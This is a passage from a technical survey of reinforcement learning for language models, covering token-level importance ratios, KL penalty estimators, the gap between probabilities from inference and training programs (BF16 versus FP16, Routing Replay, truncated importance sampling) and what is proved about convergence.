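Some of the same researchers later gave a partial defence of token ratios. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) write each token ratio as 1 + δ_t and use the approximation

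(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T.

The gradient of the right-hand side weights each token by its own ratio, so token ratios are correct to first order when the two policies are very close. With 1,000 tokens, the two sides are 1.105 and 1.100 when δ = 0.0001, but 21,000 and 11 when δ = 0.01.

In experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, a simple policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method when each batch was used for one update. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay to stay stable.

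Language models that do not generate from left to right have no natural token ratios. Ou, Han and colleagues studied diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in any order, in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025). They replaced the log-probability of a response with a lower bound on it. The ratio for whole responses was unusable until they divided its logarithm by the response length, as in GSPO. When they trained a model on Sudoku with a KL penalty in the loss, training collapsed with K1, made little progress with K3 and worked well with K2. K2 has no exponential term that can become very large, and its gradient is correct.

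### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Even responses sampled with the latest weights may not come exactly from π_θ. Developers usually generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and train with another, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that two such programs can give noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens with the same weights. The programs do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently. Within one program, the result can also depend on which other requests it is processing. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can change which experts the model uses. If every token's probability differs by 0.1% in the same direction, the probability of a 1,000-token response differs by a factor of 2.7.

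If μ_old is the policy as the sampling program computes it, the ratio for each token is

π_θ/μ_old = (π_old/μ_old) × (π_θ/π_old).

The first factor comes from the difference between programs, and the second from the updates since sampling. The training library verl therefore tracks three policies: the one that generated the text, the one that clipping uses as its starting point, and the one being trained.

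One remedy, truncated importance sampling, is to include the first factor but cap it. The cap introduces some bias but prevents a few tokens from dominating. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this stabilised training even when the sampling program used heavily rounded weights.

Another remedy is to reduce the mismatch itself by changing the number format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) traces the problem to BF16 and reports that switching to FP16 almost eliminates it. Both formats use 16 bits, but neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart in BF16 and 0.00098 apart in FP16. In exchange, FP16 covers a much smaller range of values.

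For mixture-of-experts models, a version of Routing Replay makes the training program use the experts that the sampling program chose. Zheng, Lin and colleagues note that this also changes the policy being trained, since the model would sometimes have chosen other experts. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) instead subtracts the gap between the two programs' probabilities from each token's advantage, so that training favours tokens on which the programs agree.

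*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) argues that the sampling program's policy is the one that matters, because that program generates the text users receive. An update that improves the training program's policy may not improve the sampling program's policy.

### What is proved about convergence

The strongest guarantee applies to a policy that has a separate logit z_y for each of finitely many responses. Since the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), its derivative is

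∂J/∂z_y = β π(y|x) [KL(π‖π*) − log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x))].

A softmax probability is never zero, so the derivatives are all zero only if π/π* is the same for every response, which means that π = π*. This is therefore the only stationary point of exact gradient ascent with finite logits.

With K1 in the reward and a leave-one-out baseline such as RLOO's, the update at π* also has no sampling noise. Every response has the same penalised reward, r − βK1 = β log Z(x), so the baseline cancels it exactly and the update is zero whichever responses the policy samples. In the four-response example, the penalised reward is 0 + 0.322 = 0.322 for responses without "indeed" and 0.693 − 0.371 = 0.322 for those with it.

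This does not guarantee that training with samples reaches the optimum. When two responses have equal rewards, only the KL penalty restores the right balance between them. Its gradient is proportional to β, so noise can easily overwhelm it when β is small. The argument also fails for a real network, because the network shares weights across responses.

Wang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for a more restricted kind of policy, a model that finds a path through a network of points. They assume that its next-token logits depend only on the current point and the destination. Without a KL penalty, the policy gradient always lowers the logits of steps that cannot lead to the destination. They conclude that the probability of a wrong path on the training problems goes to zero, while the variety of correct paths keeps shrinking. A KL penalty preserves variety but sometimes lowers accuracy.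 The theorem covers only training without the penalty and does not give a rate of convergence.

Even with an unbiased gradient, training may need too many samples to be feasible. For the logical formula with 100 variables, the sampled policy gradient is unbiased, but the reference generates the solution with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so any feasible number of samples would almost certainly miss it. The guarantees for χPO do bound the amount of data needed, but the data are preference comparisons for an offline method, and the bound depends on how well the reference covers good responses.
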